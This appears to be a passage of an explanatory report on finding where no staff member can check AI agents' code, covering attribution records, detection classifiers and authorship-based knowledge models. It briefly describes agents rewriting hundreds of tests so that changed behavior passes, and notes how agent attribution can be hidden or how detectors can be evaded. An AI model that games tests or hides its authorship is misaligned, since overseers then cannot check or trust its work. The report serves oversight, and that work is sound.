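# Mapping Where No Human in an Organization Can Check AI-Produced Work

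## What it means that no human can check AI-produced work

Organizations accept a growing share of their work from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and submitting code, with little human direction. In some parts of the systems these organizations run, nobody on staff could tell whether the agents' work is right. Mapping those parts means going through a system piece by piece to find where AI-produced work went in and who, if anyone, could judge it. Most of the evidence concerns software, because software teams keep a detailed history of every change, but the problem can arise in any workflow where people rely on an agent's work.

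### How a code change reaches users

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of every file and its history of changes. To change the code, a developer edits a separate copy and saves the edits as a commit, a record of which lines changed, when, and under whose name. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the commits to the main code. Automated tests run on the proposal. A colleague reads the diff (the line-by-line list of additions and deletions), asks questions, may request changes, and eventually approves the proposal. Someone merges the change into the main code, and a deployment step puts the new version into production, where people use it.

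Review does more than catch mistakes. The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that reading a colleague's pull request forces the reader to understand it, which spreads knowledge of the code among the people who will have to maintain it.

Agents can now take part in each of these steps. An agent can pick up a written task, make the change, write the tests, open the pull request and answer the reviewer's comments. The reviewer may be another agent, and some changes merge with no review at all. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code checking. The developers put the AI share of committed code at 42% and expected it to reach 65% by 2027. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing.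 These figures are self-reported. They date from early 2026 at the latest, so the AI share has probably grown since.

A repository's history is a poor guide to how closely anyone reviewed the code before merging it. Wheeler (2026) observes in *The Substrate Collapse* that the authorship record doesn't show whether a person worked through an agent's module, skimmed it, or never opened it before merging.

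### The definition of a blind spot

Each region on the map is a file, a module, a service, or a step in a workflow. A region is a blind spot when the organization accepts AI-produced work there and no available human can check it. "Accepts" means the work goes into use and other things come to depend on it. "Available" means the organization can reach the person in time for the decision. A contractor who knew the code well but left last year and does not answer email is not available.

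A region comes off the list if even one person in the organization can check the work in it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, stresses that software development has never required any one person to understand a whole system, only that the team together understand enough to change it safely. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, likewise say that the trouble starts when one member doesn't know something and nobody else on the team does either.

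*Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) gives the closest published definition, measuring an organization's exposure as the share of a system's behavior that no maintainer can currently explain. A blind spot, by contrast, is a place where no human in the organization can check AI-produced work. A team that can't explain how a route-planning module finds its routes, for example, might still be able to check them by testing whether every route is legal and shorter than the old one.

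Blind spots are easy to confuse with work that nobody happened to check. Suppose an agent corrects a rounding error in the invoicing code overnight, the tests pass, and the change merges automatically without anyone looking at it. But two people on the team wrote the invoicing code, and either could tell in ten minutes whether the correction is right. The change is only unreviewed, and the team can fix that by asking one of them to look. Conversely, someone may approve a change they are in no position to judge. Osmani complains that organizations still assume that if code has been reviewed, someone understands it.

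Work that nobody owns can still be checked, so a missing owner doesn't by itself create a blind spot. After a reorganization, the small service that sends password-reset emails may drop off every team's list while an agent keeps updating it. Nobody is responsible for the service, but any of a dozen engineers could read its two hundred lines. The organization needs to assign it to someone, which takes an afternoon. If nobody understands a region, assigning an owner changes who gets called about problems but doesn't enable anyone to check the work.

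Code that nobody wrote by hand can also be well understood. An engineer can have an agent write a date parser, read every line, test it on leap years and odd time zones, and explain why it handles them as it does. Wheeler allows that people may completely understand a generated module after thorough review.

Ginac uses an invented case to show how good records can conceal a blind spot. An engineer built the retry logic of a payment service three years ago and knows it better than anyone. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework it. She reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. Then customers start seeing duplicate charges. Her design prevents these by comparing keys and not charging again when a retry has the same key as an earlier attempt. She looks at that check first and finds it working as she intended. But one of the generated changes had moved the place where the service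 creates the key, so each retry now gets a new key and counts as a new payment. This part of the system has an owner, an expert and a full set of approvals, but the expert's understanding no longer matches the system. Ginac calls this divergence and distinguishes it from non-construction, in which the people maintaining a system never understood it.

### What "can check" depends on

With a free day and a reason for suspicion, that engineer might have traced the key's new path and caught the fault. Saying that someone "can check" work is therefore shorthand for saying that they can do a particular kind of check with the knowledge they have, in the time allowed and with the tools permitted.

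Being willing to check AI-produced work is not enough without the knowledge to do it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analyzed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden over an eight-week project. Students often turned to AI because they lacked knowledge of some part of the work, which also left them unable to see when the AI was wrong. Ahmad concludes that verification is "a competence, not merely a behavior". The diaries are students' own accounts, and working professionals may do better, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who uses AI for work they don't understand.

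Ginac proposes distinguishing missing knowledge from inattention by instructing the person to verify and seeing whether performance recovers. If it does, the person could check but had not been doing so. The two are hard to tell apart from outcomes alone. Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev about an assignment in which a coding assistant proposed a confident-sounding but completely broken fix for a security flaw, and about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have found the fault if someone had told them to look for one.

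Whether someone can check AI-produced work depends partly on the time and tools available. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 78 novice programmers built a course-scheduling application. Some worked by hand, some used AI freely, and some used AI but had to explain each generated piece to a grading model before they could insert it. Both AI groups got more of the application working than the group that wrote by hand, and did not differ from each other. Participants then had thirty minutes, without AI, to repair a bug planted in code they had just accepted. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had had to explain the code. These were beginners in a single session, and more of them might well have succeeded with a day to work or access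 to AI. A claim that someone can check a region should therefore state the conditions, which should be chosen to fit the use. For an outage, the realistic test may be an hour without a working AI service, while a planned change can allow a week and all available tools.

An AI explanation can help a person read unfamiliar code, but if that person cannot judge the explanation, the check still depends on the AI.

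The kinds of check also differ in what they can establish:

- **Reading** the code is the ordinary form of review. It is weakest where the output is tidy, since, as Osmani notes, clean formatting and surface correctness are the very signals that used to give reviewers confidence.
- **Predicting behavior** asks more of the person. Wheeler lists what would count as evidence of understanding: forecasting what the system does with inputs the person has not seen, finding where a given change must go, telling essential behaviors from incidental ones, reconstructing the reason for a design decision. Even so, people can perform comprehension without having it, as students do in examinations.
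- **Testing against an independent specification** can work without anyone reading the code, provided that the specification really is independent. Osmani describes an agent that changes how a program behaves and rewrites hundreds of tests to match. The tests then pass, and a human still has to decide whether all those test changes were right. Tests also miss what nobody thought of; no one writes a test that an item should stay visible while a user drags it.
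- **Judging results** means looking at what comes out, such as a total or a finished page. It is often the only check open to a manager. It serves well where errors are quick and obvious, and badly in a case like the duplicate charges, where the first people to see the error are the customers.

### Why somebody used to know

Until recently, a team could usually assume that at least one person had understood a piece of code at some time. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) gives the standard account of why. Naur argued that programming mainly produces a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part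 of the text corresponds to in the real world and why that part is as it is. When asked for something new, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs. Naur thought that no document could carry this ability, because nobody can write rules for recognizing such resemblances.

His evidence came from his own experience or that of people directly involved. In one case, a group had written a compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and much written discussion of the design. In several major cases, they still proposed additions that ignored features the documentation discussed at length and would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The first group spotted these problems at once and offered simple alternatives.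 Later programmers worked without such guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the accumulated patches had made it useless.

Naur said a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results. People discover that it is dead only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently, and they tend to discover blind spots the same way.

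Writing code used to protect against this, though imperfectly. Wheeler argues that a human generally had to write code before it could enter a repository, and writing anything non-trivial forced that person to work out, at least temporarily, what it should do and how. People forgot, and they pasted in snippets they had never understood, but the work of adding code usually produced an understanding of it. Merging code doesn't require that effort. According to LeadDev, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, made the same observation, saying that people reviewing machine-written code have to rebuild the understanding that used to come with writing it.

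The change also undermines Naur's remedy. He believed that a new team could not recover a theory from documentation alone, and advised it to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh. An agent can now produce new text with little effort, but Ginac considers this useless as a cure because the value of the exercise lay in the thinking people did along the way. Storey is more hopeful, and suggests having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or new design elements to help a team rebuild its understanding. The success of this approach presumably depends largely on whether people make those design choices themselves. Neither author reports a trial of it.

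### Comprehension debt, cognitive debt, epistemic debt

This loss has several names, all modeled on "technical debt", the established metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Ahmad credits "comprehension debt" to Jason Gorman, who used it in a September 2025 blog post for the time that teams will later spend understanding code they produced too fast to take in. Osmani took up the term in March 2026, defining it as the gap between how much code exists in a system and how much of it any human genuinely understands. Ahmad's diary study then applied it to student teams.

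The term "cognitive debt" appeared in the title of a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues of people writing essays with an AI assistant. That October, a passage that Willison (2025) posted on his blog applied it to coding. The term spread after a February 2026 blog post by Storey (2026), a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria. LeadDev says she coined it, but she wrote in the post that it was already "gaining traction". She uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding. Her example is a student team that, seven or eight weeks into a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but the larger problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

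The term "epistemic debt" predates the current wave of AI coding. *Epistemic Debt* (Ionescu, Schlund and Schmidbauer, 2020) introduced it for manufacturers that depend on complex software whose internals they do not understand. Sankaranarayanan applied it to AI-generated code, which a developer may own legally but not "cognitively".

Writers do not yet use these terms consistently. Tavantzis and colleagues, who reviewed 76 practitioner articles and similar sources, associate comprehension debt with individuals and cognitive debt with teams, but Ahmad defines comprehension debt by what a team knows. Wheeler considers the spread of synonyms typical of a quantity that nobody can yet measure. For mapping, it matters more that all these debts are matters of degree, so a team can fall a little short of understanding everywhere and still have someone who could check each part.

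### What was already true of older systems

Many organizations did not understand their software before AI either. Justin Megawarne, cofounder of the consultancy Megaslice, told LeadDev that this is "the same problem we had before AI", only faster. Storey mostly agrees, noting that developers have long relied on libraries they did not fully understand and on answers copied from the web. Others blame poor discipline and argue that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and good documentation would prevent the loss of understanding. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) agrees in principle but replies that AI has made new structure so easy to produce that even disciplined teams must deliberately limit it to keep up. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, regards talk of cognitive debt as a lament. People still disagree about whether anyone needs to read code at all.

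The sceptics are right about the history, so a system can become a blind spot without any decline in what people know about it. A twenty-year-old billing system that nobody can explain becomes a blind spot, in the sense used here, only when an agent's first change to it goes live.

AI increases the volume and speed of work and leaves no author to ask about it. Senior engineers could once review code faster than their juniors could write it, but Osmani points out that a junior with an agent can now generate code faster than a senior can critically audit it. The missing author is a new kind of problem. The history of an obscure old function usually named the person who wrote it, and sometimes that person still worked nearby or had left notes. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that when an AI coding session ends, the knowledge in it is gone, with "No forwarding address".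 Saving the session's plans and prompts helps, but asking a model afterwards why the code is as it is may produce only a plausible, invented reason.

### The order of the task

Under this definition, a search for blind spots has to start by establishing which of the organization's work AI produced. The organization can then use version-control history and ownership records to estimate who is likely to know each region, and measure how much of the AI-produced work humans reviewed. These records are easy to consult across a whole system, but they don't prove that anyone understands the work, as the payment engineer's approvals illustrate. So the organization has to test people directly, at least in the regions where an error would do the most harm. It needs these tests before it can combine the results in a map and act on them by moving reviewers, training people or restricting what agents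 may change.

One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommends doing a small version of this every quarter by listing the files that change most often, checking which ones came from AI, and testing whether two engineers can explain each one.

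## Finding which work AI produced

The search for blind spots starts with working out which work came from AI and which from people. In Git, the version-control system most software teams use, the git blame command shows which commit last changed a line and under whose name. *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that the command can't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change. Teams need other evidence. Roughly from most to least reliable, they can use logs from the AI tools, accounts that belong to agents, labels and signatures on changes, developers' own declarations, and classifiers that guess from the content of a change.

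### Logs from the AI tools

The most reliable record is one that a tool makes while someone is writing the code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) used a log of where each changed byte came from to calculate what fraction of each finished line came from AI features, so a line that an agent wrote and a person half retyped counts as partly AI's. However, the paper puts inline completion, where the tool finishes a line as the developer types, in the same category as editing by an agent. This limits the data's use for mapping, because a developer who accepted code a phrase at a time has presumably read it, while someone whose agent wrote the whole file may not have.

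Many logs are coarser. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company through its logs from two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. They treated these logs as the true record of who used AI and when. But the logs gave only monthly totals for each developer, which can't show which files contain AI-written lines. The logs also began only in 2025 and left out other AI tools the developers used. Cursor also offers a dashboard that estimates the AI share of committed lines, but it works only within Cursor, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*.

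Logs can still reveal AI use that doesn't appear in a repository's history. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 repositories whose developers had logged sessions with coding agents. In 57.1% of the repositories, no commit counted as AI-authored. Some sessions in those repositories may have produced nothing that anyone kept, while others may have produced code that was committed under a person's name.

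### Agent accounts

Some agents commit code under their own accounts. A team can find this work by matching each commit's author against a list of known agents, and a match is rarely wrong. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, ran a census of more than 180 million repositories and checked samples by hand. Every match they checked on an agent's account was correct.

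Searching for an AI agent's account misses most of the agent's work. Khosravani and Mockus combined several methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to late 2025. They found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, by searching for the agent's account. They found almost all the others only through a signature in the commit message.

Other agents work under the developer's name and leave no signature. In data from December 2024, the census found Cursor's configuration files in 28,909 projects but no commits that it could attribute to Cursor. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a tracker of agent activity on public repositories, puts such tools in a separate category, "no public signature", and warns readers not to mistake invisible use for low use.

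### Labels and commit trailers

Commit trailers and pull request labels can credit an agent even when the account belongs to a person. A trailer is a structured line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by" followed by an agent's name, and a label is a tag on a pull request. Detecting trailers mostly takes a list of names, although *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents sometimes vary the capitalization. The list has to be long, since *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found identifiable traces of 29 AI coding tools.

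A commit trailer shows that an agent took part in the commit, but not how much of it the agent wrote. A label on a whole pull request is even less precise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that one request can contain a person's outline, a generated implementation, generated tests and later human repairs.

Developers can also turn these signatures off (*Agentic Much?*, 2026). Horikawa, Li and colleagues give examples in *Agent or Human?* (2026): Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets users or administrators disable its trailer. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting GitHub Copilot in three consecutive releases. A sudden jump in a team's measured AI share may therefore mean only that people updated their editors.

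Merging can accidentally remove an AI agent's signature. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, combining all its commits into one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) explains that the new commit has only the message produced by the merge, so the original trailers may not survive. An existing dataset lists 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's agent Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, a gap they put down to squashing. A team that squashes should look for attribution in pull requests as well as commits.

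Configuration files are a weaker trace because a file of instructions for an agent shows that someone set the agent up, but not which code it wrote. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers 4,738 repositories with such files and found AI-co-authored commits in only 3,392. In the rest, either nobody had committed the agent's work or the commits didn't credit the agent. If a repository has agent instructions but no AI-co-authored commits, its attribution is probably poor.

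### Declarations by developers

A team can also ask people to say when they used AI. The person who made a change may know something no log recorded, such as that they pasted a function from a chat window. But people don't always remember. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), developers described having trouble separating AI-generated code from their own after a long session. They may not be able to tell by reading it, either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably recognize machine-generated code without help. So it is better to ask when someone opens the pull request than months later.

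People may also have reasons to misstate how much of the work AI did. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The contributor said that AI had only supplied autocompletion. The maintainer closed the request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The commits had no agent signature, and the record doesn't show who was right.

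Some developers declare AI use in the code itself, with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, used these comments to build a large dataset, combining hand-written rules with a language model:

1. They searched GitHub for 66 phrases, pairing six words such as "by" and "using" with the names of 11 AI tools. After a first filter borrowed from earlier work, they had 44,616 files.
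2. Many of these were false leads. A comment may mention ChatGPT because the program sends requests to it, for example. Stricter rules kept only comments that credited AI with producing code, which left 8,268 files.
3. A language model, ChatGPT 5-mini, judged files that the rules could not classify and added 10,932 more. The researchers settled the remaining cases by hand, adding 683.
4. After removing duplicates, they had 19,816 files. They then worked out which function or file each comment referred to.

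The researchers checked samples by hand. Of 100 files that the rules accepted, 88 involved AI, and of 100 that the rules rejected, 95 did not. For the language model, the figures were 85 and 93. Matching comments to code was correct for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 whole files.

Roughly one in seven or eight accepted files was therefore a mistake, which is tolerable for a first pass. The bigger limitation is that the checks covered only files with a comment mentioning an AI tool. They don't measure how much AI-written code lacks such a comment, which is probably most of it. An organization could use the method to find some of its older AI-written code, but not to show that the rest is human-written.

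### Classifiers that guess from the content

If a change has no signature and nobody remembers making it, only its content can indicate whether AI produced it. Horikawa and colleagues tested how well content reveals agents' work, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories. They identified agents' commits by their signatures, removed the signatures, and trained classifiers to tell those commits from the rest. They tested the classifiers on repositories not used in training.

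Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, the best classifier ranked the agent's as more likely to be agent work about 86% of the time. But only 33% of the commits it flagged were agents' work, because agents made just 5.9% of the commits in the test and the classifier wrongly flagged many human ones. In a batch of 10,000 commits with 590 from agents, it would flag about 880, of which about 290 would be agents' work, and miss the other 300 agent commits. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because some of the commits counted as human could be unsigned agent work.

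The classifiers recognized Claude Code commits mostly by their size and the length of their messages, not by the code itself. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human message in the same repository. When the researchers compared Claude Code commits only with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, one classifier's score fell from 0.786 to 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. Telling an agent to make small commits with short messages would remove most of what these classifiers detect.

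The classifiers also perform poorly on agents missing from their training data. The classifier that had done best overall scored 0.524 on Claude Code commits when it was trained without any. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a strong general-purpose model, was given 16 examples and tested on a smaller sample, and did only about as well as the purpose-built classifiers.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much higher score, 97.2% on a measure that combines precision and recall. But its classifier had an easier task, because every pull request came from one of five agents and it only had to identify which one. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that classifier scores can help decide which commits to check first, but can't replace a record of who wrote them.

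### Recording authorship line by line

They urge the makers of coding agents to record attribution when the commit is made, since nobody can recover it reliably afterwards. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for such records, and Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) names Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among its supporters. Each record covers one version of the code and lists, for each file, the line ranges that came from a conversation with an AI tool. It can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation, and it can label the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To look up a line, a developer uses git blame to find the version that last changed it and then opens that version's record.

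The specification doesn't settle where to store the records or what should happen to them when a merge rewrites the history, which is when trailers get lost. In November 2026 it was still a request for comments, at the same version as in January, 0.1.0. Thoughtworks gave it the cautious rating "Assess" in April.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, marks the lines that a supported agent writes each time it edits a file. When the developer commits, Git AI stores the marks in a note attached to the commit, and it rewrites the note to match if a squash or another operation replaces that commit. In October 2025, its documentation warned that copying and pasting lost the attribution and that formatting tools could cause AI-written lines to be marked as human-written. The current documentation still lists gaps, including files that developers rename with Git's own command. Four Signals' *Same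 mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired the founders for its Codex team, and Git AI now describes itself as part of OpenAI.

Git AI counts whatever changes between one agent edit and the next as human work, so code from an AI tool it doesn't support would presumably be recorded as human-written. Git AI also has to be installed on every developer's machine, and it can't attribute code that people committed before they installed it. An organization that adopts it today will have good records for new work but will be as uncertain as before about everything else.

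### Why the figures differ so much

Published figures for AI's share of code are hard to reconcile. In a test on data from June 2025 to August 2026, Horikawa and colleagues could trace 5.9% of commits to agents. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) puts the share at 51.9%, based on a survey of developers at more than 400 companies. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests had an AI label by April 2026.

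Part of the gap is probably real, because companies that pay for AI tools and push staff to use them may well use more AI than established open-source projects do. The units also differ, since a labeled pull request counts as AI-authored even if a person wrote half of it.

The rest comes from how people measure. Traceable use gives a minimum estimate because it leaves out agents that leave no identifying mark on their work. Horikawa and colleagues excluded Codex because their rules could not identify its commits.

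Survey answers measure developers' impressions. DX assumes that developers answer based on how often they hand work to AI, not how many lines it writes, so it interprets its own figure as a share of workload. It expects some undercounting where agents work without supervision and some overcounting where developers think using AI makes them look productive.

How a company labels AI-produced work depends on local habits. He et al. could not see how the company they studied attached its label, and they caution that it may miss AI use or wrongly attribute work to AI.

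### Estimating what the labels miss

An organization can correct its count of AI-written work by checking a sample of the unlabeled work. Suppose a company merged 1,000 code changes last quarter, and 300 were labeled as AI-written. It picks 100 of the other 700 at random, asks the people who submitted them whether they used AI, and looks for matching tool logs. It finds AI use in 20. If the same share of all 700 used AI, the labels missed 140 changes, and the total is 440.

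The estimate is rough. With a sample of 100, the true rate among the unlabeled changes could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which puts the total between about 390 and 500. The estimate also assumes that all 300 labels are right and that the check catches every use of AI.

The location of the 140 missed changes matters more than their number for finding blind spots. Suppose the company has ten services, each with 100 of the changes. If the missed changes are spread evenly, each service has 14, and the map is slightly wrong everywhere. But missed changes tend to cluster, because one team may squash its commits or one developer may have switched off the trailer. Say that 60 of them are in the tax service, which has five labeled changes. Based on the labels, AI's share there would appear to be 5%, but it is actually 65%. The history also lists a developer as the author of those 60 changes, so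 anyone who checks it would assume that this person knows the code. The tax service would therefore look like one of the company's safest regions even though it could be the worst blind spot.

The company can detect this from the sample if it breaks the results down by service. About 14 of the 100 sampled changes would come from the tax service, and around nine of them would turn out to involve AI. In a smaller region, the sample might include only one or two changes, or none. The company should therefore draw extra samples from regions where a mistake would be serious, even if they have few labels.

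### Regions with poor attribution

If an organization can't tell who wrote the code in a region, it should mark that region as unknown on the map, not as human-written. If a person did write the code, someone spends a little time confirming that a colleague understands it. But if an agent wrote it and the organization marks it as human-written, the region drops out of the search, and people may not look at it again until something breaks.

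Checking when each line of code was last changed can shrink the area where nobody knows whether AI did the work. Horikawa and colleagues end their pre-AI period on June 29, 2021, when GitHub released the first preview of Copilot. AI almost certainly didn't write a line that hasn't changed since then.

Attribution matters less where agents write nearly everything. A company with AI labels on 90% of its pull requests loses little by treating the other 10% as unknown, and can move directly to asking who can check each region.

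## Estimating how many people understand each part of the code

Once an organization knows roughly which code came from agents, it has to work out who understands each part of the system. Interviewing every developer about thousands of files is impractical, so researchers have built knowledge models, formulas that use version-control records to estimate how well a developer knows a file. These models assume that people understand the code they wrote or changed. Researchers tested them mostly on handwritten code, so a team using one today needs to know how accurate it was in those tests and how agents' work affects that accuracy.

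### Scoring a developer's knowledge of a file

Fritz, Murphy and colleagues (2013), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, used a score called the Degree of Authorship, or DOA:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, AC is the number other people have made, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weights come from a study of Java developers. Creating a file adds as much to the score as nearly seven later changes. Each change by someone else lowers the score by less than the one before, so the first ten lower it by 0.77 in total and the next ten by 0.21.

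The full Degree of Knowledge model also counts opening and editing the file in a code editor, so it can detect someone who studies code without changing it. But it requires a plug-in in every developer's editor, which makes it hard to use in a large study and impossible to apply to past work.

To decide who counts as an expert on a file, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, divide each developer's score on the file by the highest score anyone has on it, so the top scorer gets 1. A developer is an expert if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293, the constant in the formula. They chose these thresholds by inspecting 120 files and comparing the results with git blame. Git blame also records who wrote the code, so this comparison didn't test who knew it.

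These thresholds don't screen out agents' work. If an agent creates a file under Ana's name and nobody else changes it, she scores at least 4.39, the highest score on the file, so she counts as its expert even if she has never opened it.

DOA ignores how big the file is and how long ago the developer last worked on it. Cury, Avelino and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Source Code File Experts*, found that both were related to how well developers said they knew a file. A newer model, the Degree of Expertise (DOE), includes them. Cury and Avelino (2024), in *Knowledge Islands*, give the formula as:

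DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 × ln(1 + Adds) + 0.36151 × FA − 0.19421 × ln(1 + NumDays) − 0.28761 × ln(Size)

Adds is the number of lines the developer has added to the file, NumDays is the number of days since the developer last committed a change to it, and Size is the file's length in lines. FA means the same as in DOA.

Suppose a developer created a 200-line file, added all 200 lines, and last edited it 30 days ago. The formula gives a score of 5.282 + 1.229 + 0.362 − 0.667 − 1.524 ≈ 4.68.

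If AI wrote 39% of the lines, a team might credit the developer with only the other 122. That lowers the score to 4.57, about the same drop as if the developer had last edited the file 55 days ago instead of 30. The drop is small because the formula uses the logarithm of the added lines. Crediting every line to AI lowers the score to 3.45. The developer still gets credit for creating the file and for editing it recently, even if an agent did both.

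### Calculating the truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a system without anyone who knows it. Avelino and colleagues estimate it in five steps:

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation and libraries that other organizations wrote.
2. Merge the accounts of any developer who has committed under more than one name or email address.
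3. Trace the history of each file, following it through any changes of name.
4. Calculate the DOA of everyone who has changed each file, and use the thresholds to pick out its experts.
5. Check whether at least half of the files have an expert. If so, remove the developer who is an expert on the most files and check again. When fewer than half of the files have an expert, stop. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

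Suppose a system has ten files. Ana is an expert on files 1 to 4, Ben on files 4 to 7, and Chen on files 7 to 10. Each covers four files, so the algorithm can remove any of them first, say Ana. Without her, files 1 to 3 have no expert, but the other seven still do. Removing Ben as well leaves only Chen's four files with an expert. That is fewer than half, so the truck factor is 2.

Now suppose that agents wrote files 1 to 3 under Ana's name and files 8 to 10 under Chen's, and that nobody studied them. The history looks the same, so the algorithm still returns 2. But people understand only files 4 to 7. That is fewer than half of the files even before anyone leaves, so the true value is 0.

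When Avelino and colleagues applied the algorithm to 133 popular open-source projects, 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when they included the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers contribute, but only 2 without those recipes. Agents that add many small files under many developers' names could make a team look safer in the same way.

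A single figure for a whole system also doesn't show where the gaps are. Cury and Avelino's tool, Knowledge Islands, calculates a truck factor for every folder and file, using DOE instead of DOA. It displays the results on a tree of the system, with darker orange for lower values, and identifies experts who haven't committed anything for a year. This is already a kind of map, but in the ten-file example it would still show Ana as the expert on files 1 to 3.

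### How well the estimates matched developers' own judgments

Avelino and colleagues checked their results by asking the projects' developers, and got usable replies for 62 projects. In 84% of the clear answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the people the algorithm picked were the main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them. Most of those who disagreed said other people could take over, and two projects had already lost their main author and carried on. Some respondents complained that the list favored people who had written much of the code years ago and had since moved on.

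For a map, it is more useful to know whether the scores are right for individual files. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2018), in *Who Can Maintain this Code?*, asked 159 developers from ten systems to rate their knowledge of particular files from 1 to 5, and took a rating of 4 or 5 to mean the developer could maintain the file. They compared the ratings with three estimates: DOA, the number of commits, and the share of current lines that git blame credited to the developer. All three scored between 60% and 67% on a measure that combines how well an estimate identifies developers who can maintain a file and how well it identifies those who can't.

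Everyone in the survey had changed the files they rated, but more than half of the ratings were 3 or below. So even before AI agents, having your name in a file's history was weak evidence that you knew the file. One developer explained that in a file of more than 1,000 lines, you can be familiar with the part you changed and know almost nothing about the rest.

In 96 cases, all three estimates also missed someone who claimed to know a file well. Some of these people had made a small change within the past month, and some of the files were so short that a single line was a sizable contribution. In more than half of the cases, the researchers found no explanation in the commit history. Two developers said they had learned about files by helping to design the system, and another had apparently learned about one by writing new code that relied on it.

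Cury, Avelino and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2022, covering 111 open-source projects and two at the telecommunications company Ericsson. They measured how strongly 12 facts from the projects' history correlated with developers' ratings of their own knowledge, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Having created the file had the strongest correlation, at 0.33, followed by the number of lines added, at 0.31. The number of commits, the most common measure in earlier research, had a correlation of only 0.20.

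On the open-source files, DOA identified 97% of the people who considered themselves experts, but only 55% of the people it named were experts by their own account. Since 54% of all the ratings came from self-declared experts, a formula that named everyone would have been right 54% of the time and missed no experts. At this setting, DOA barely distinguished experts from other people. It did better at Ericsson, where 61% of the people it named were experts, compared with 47% of everyone in the data. Machine-learning classifiers that used the four facts in DOE reached 73% on the open-source files, although their advantage was less clear at Ericsson.

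The researchers had set DOA's threshold to best balance naming too many people against naming too few. That suits a team that wants help with a bug and can ask a second person if the first doesn't know. A team looking for blind spots needs a stricter threshold. Missing a real expert only wastes a little time on investigating a file that someone understands, but if the formula lists an expert for a file that nobody understands, the team will overlook that file.

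All these figures rely on people judging their own knowledge, and Cury and colleagues acknowledge that some may have exaggerated it. Only 7% of the open-source developers they contacted replied. The two file-level surveys also left out anyone who had never changed the file in question, so they can't show how much more a file's contributors knew than everyone else.

### What organizations lose when people leave

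Staff turnover gives some idea of what happens to code after everyone who wrote it has left. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhu and colleagues studied the Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They assumed that only the last person to change a line understands it, and counted a file as abandoned once people who had left were the last to change at least 90% of its lines.

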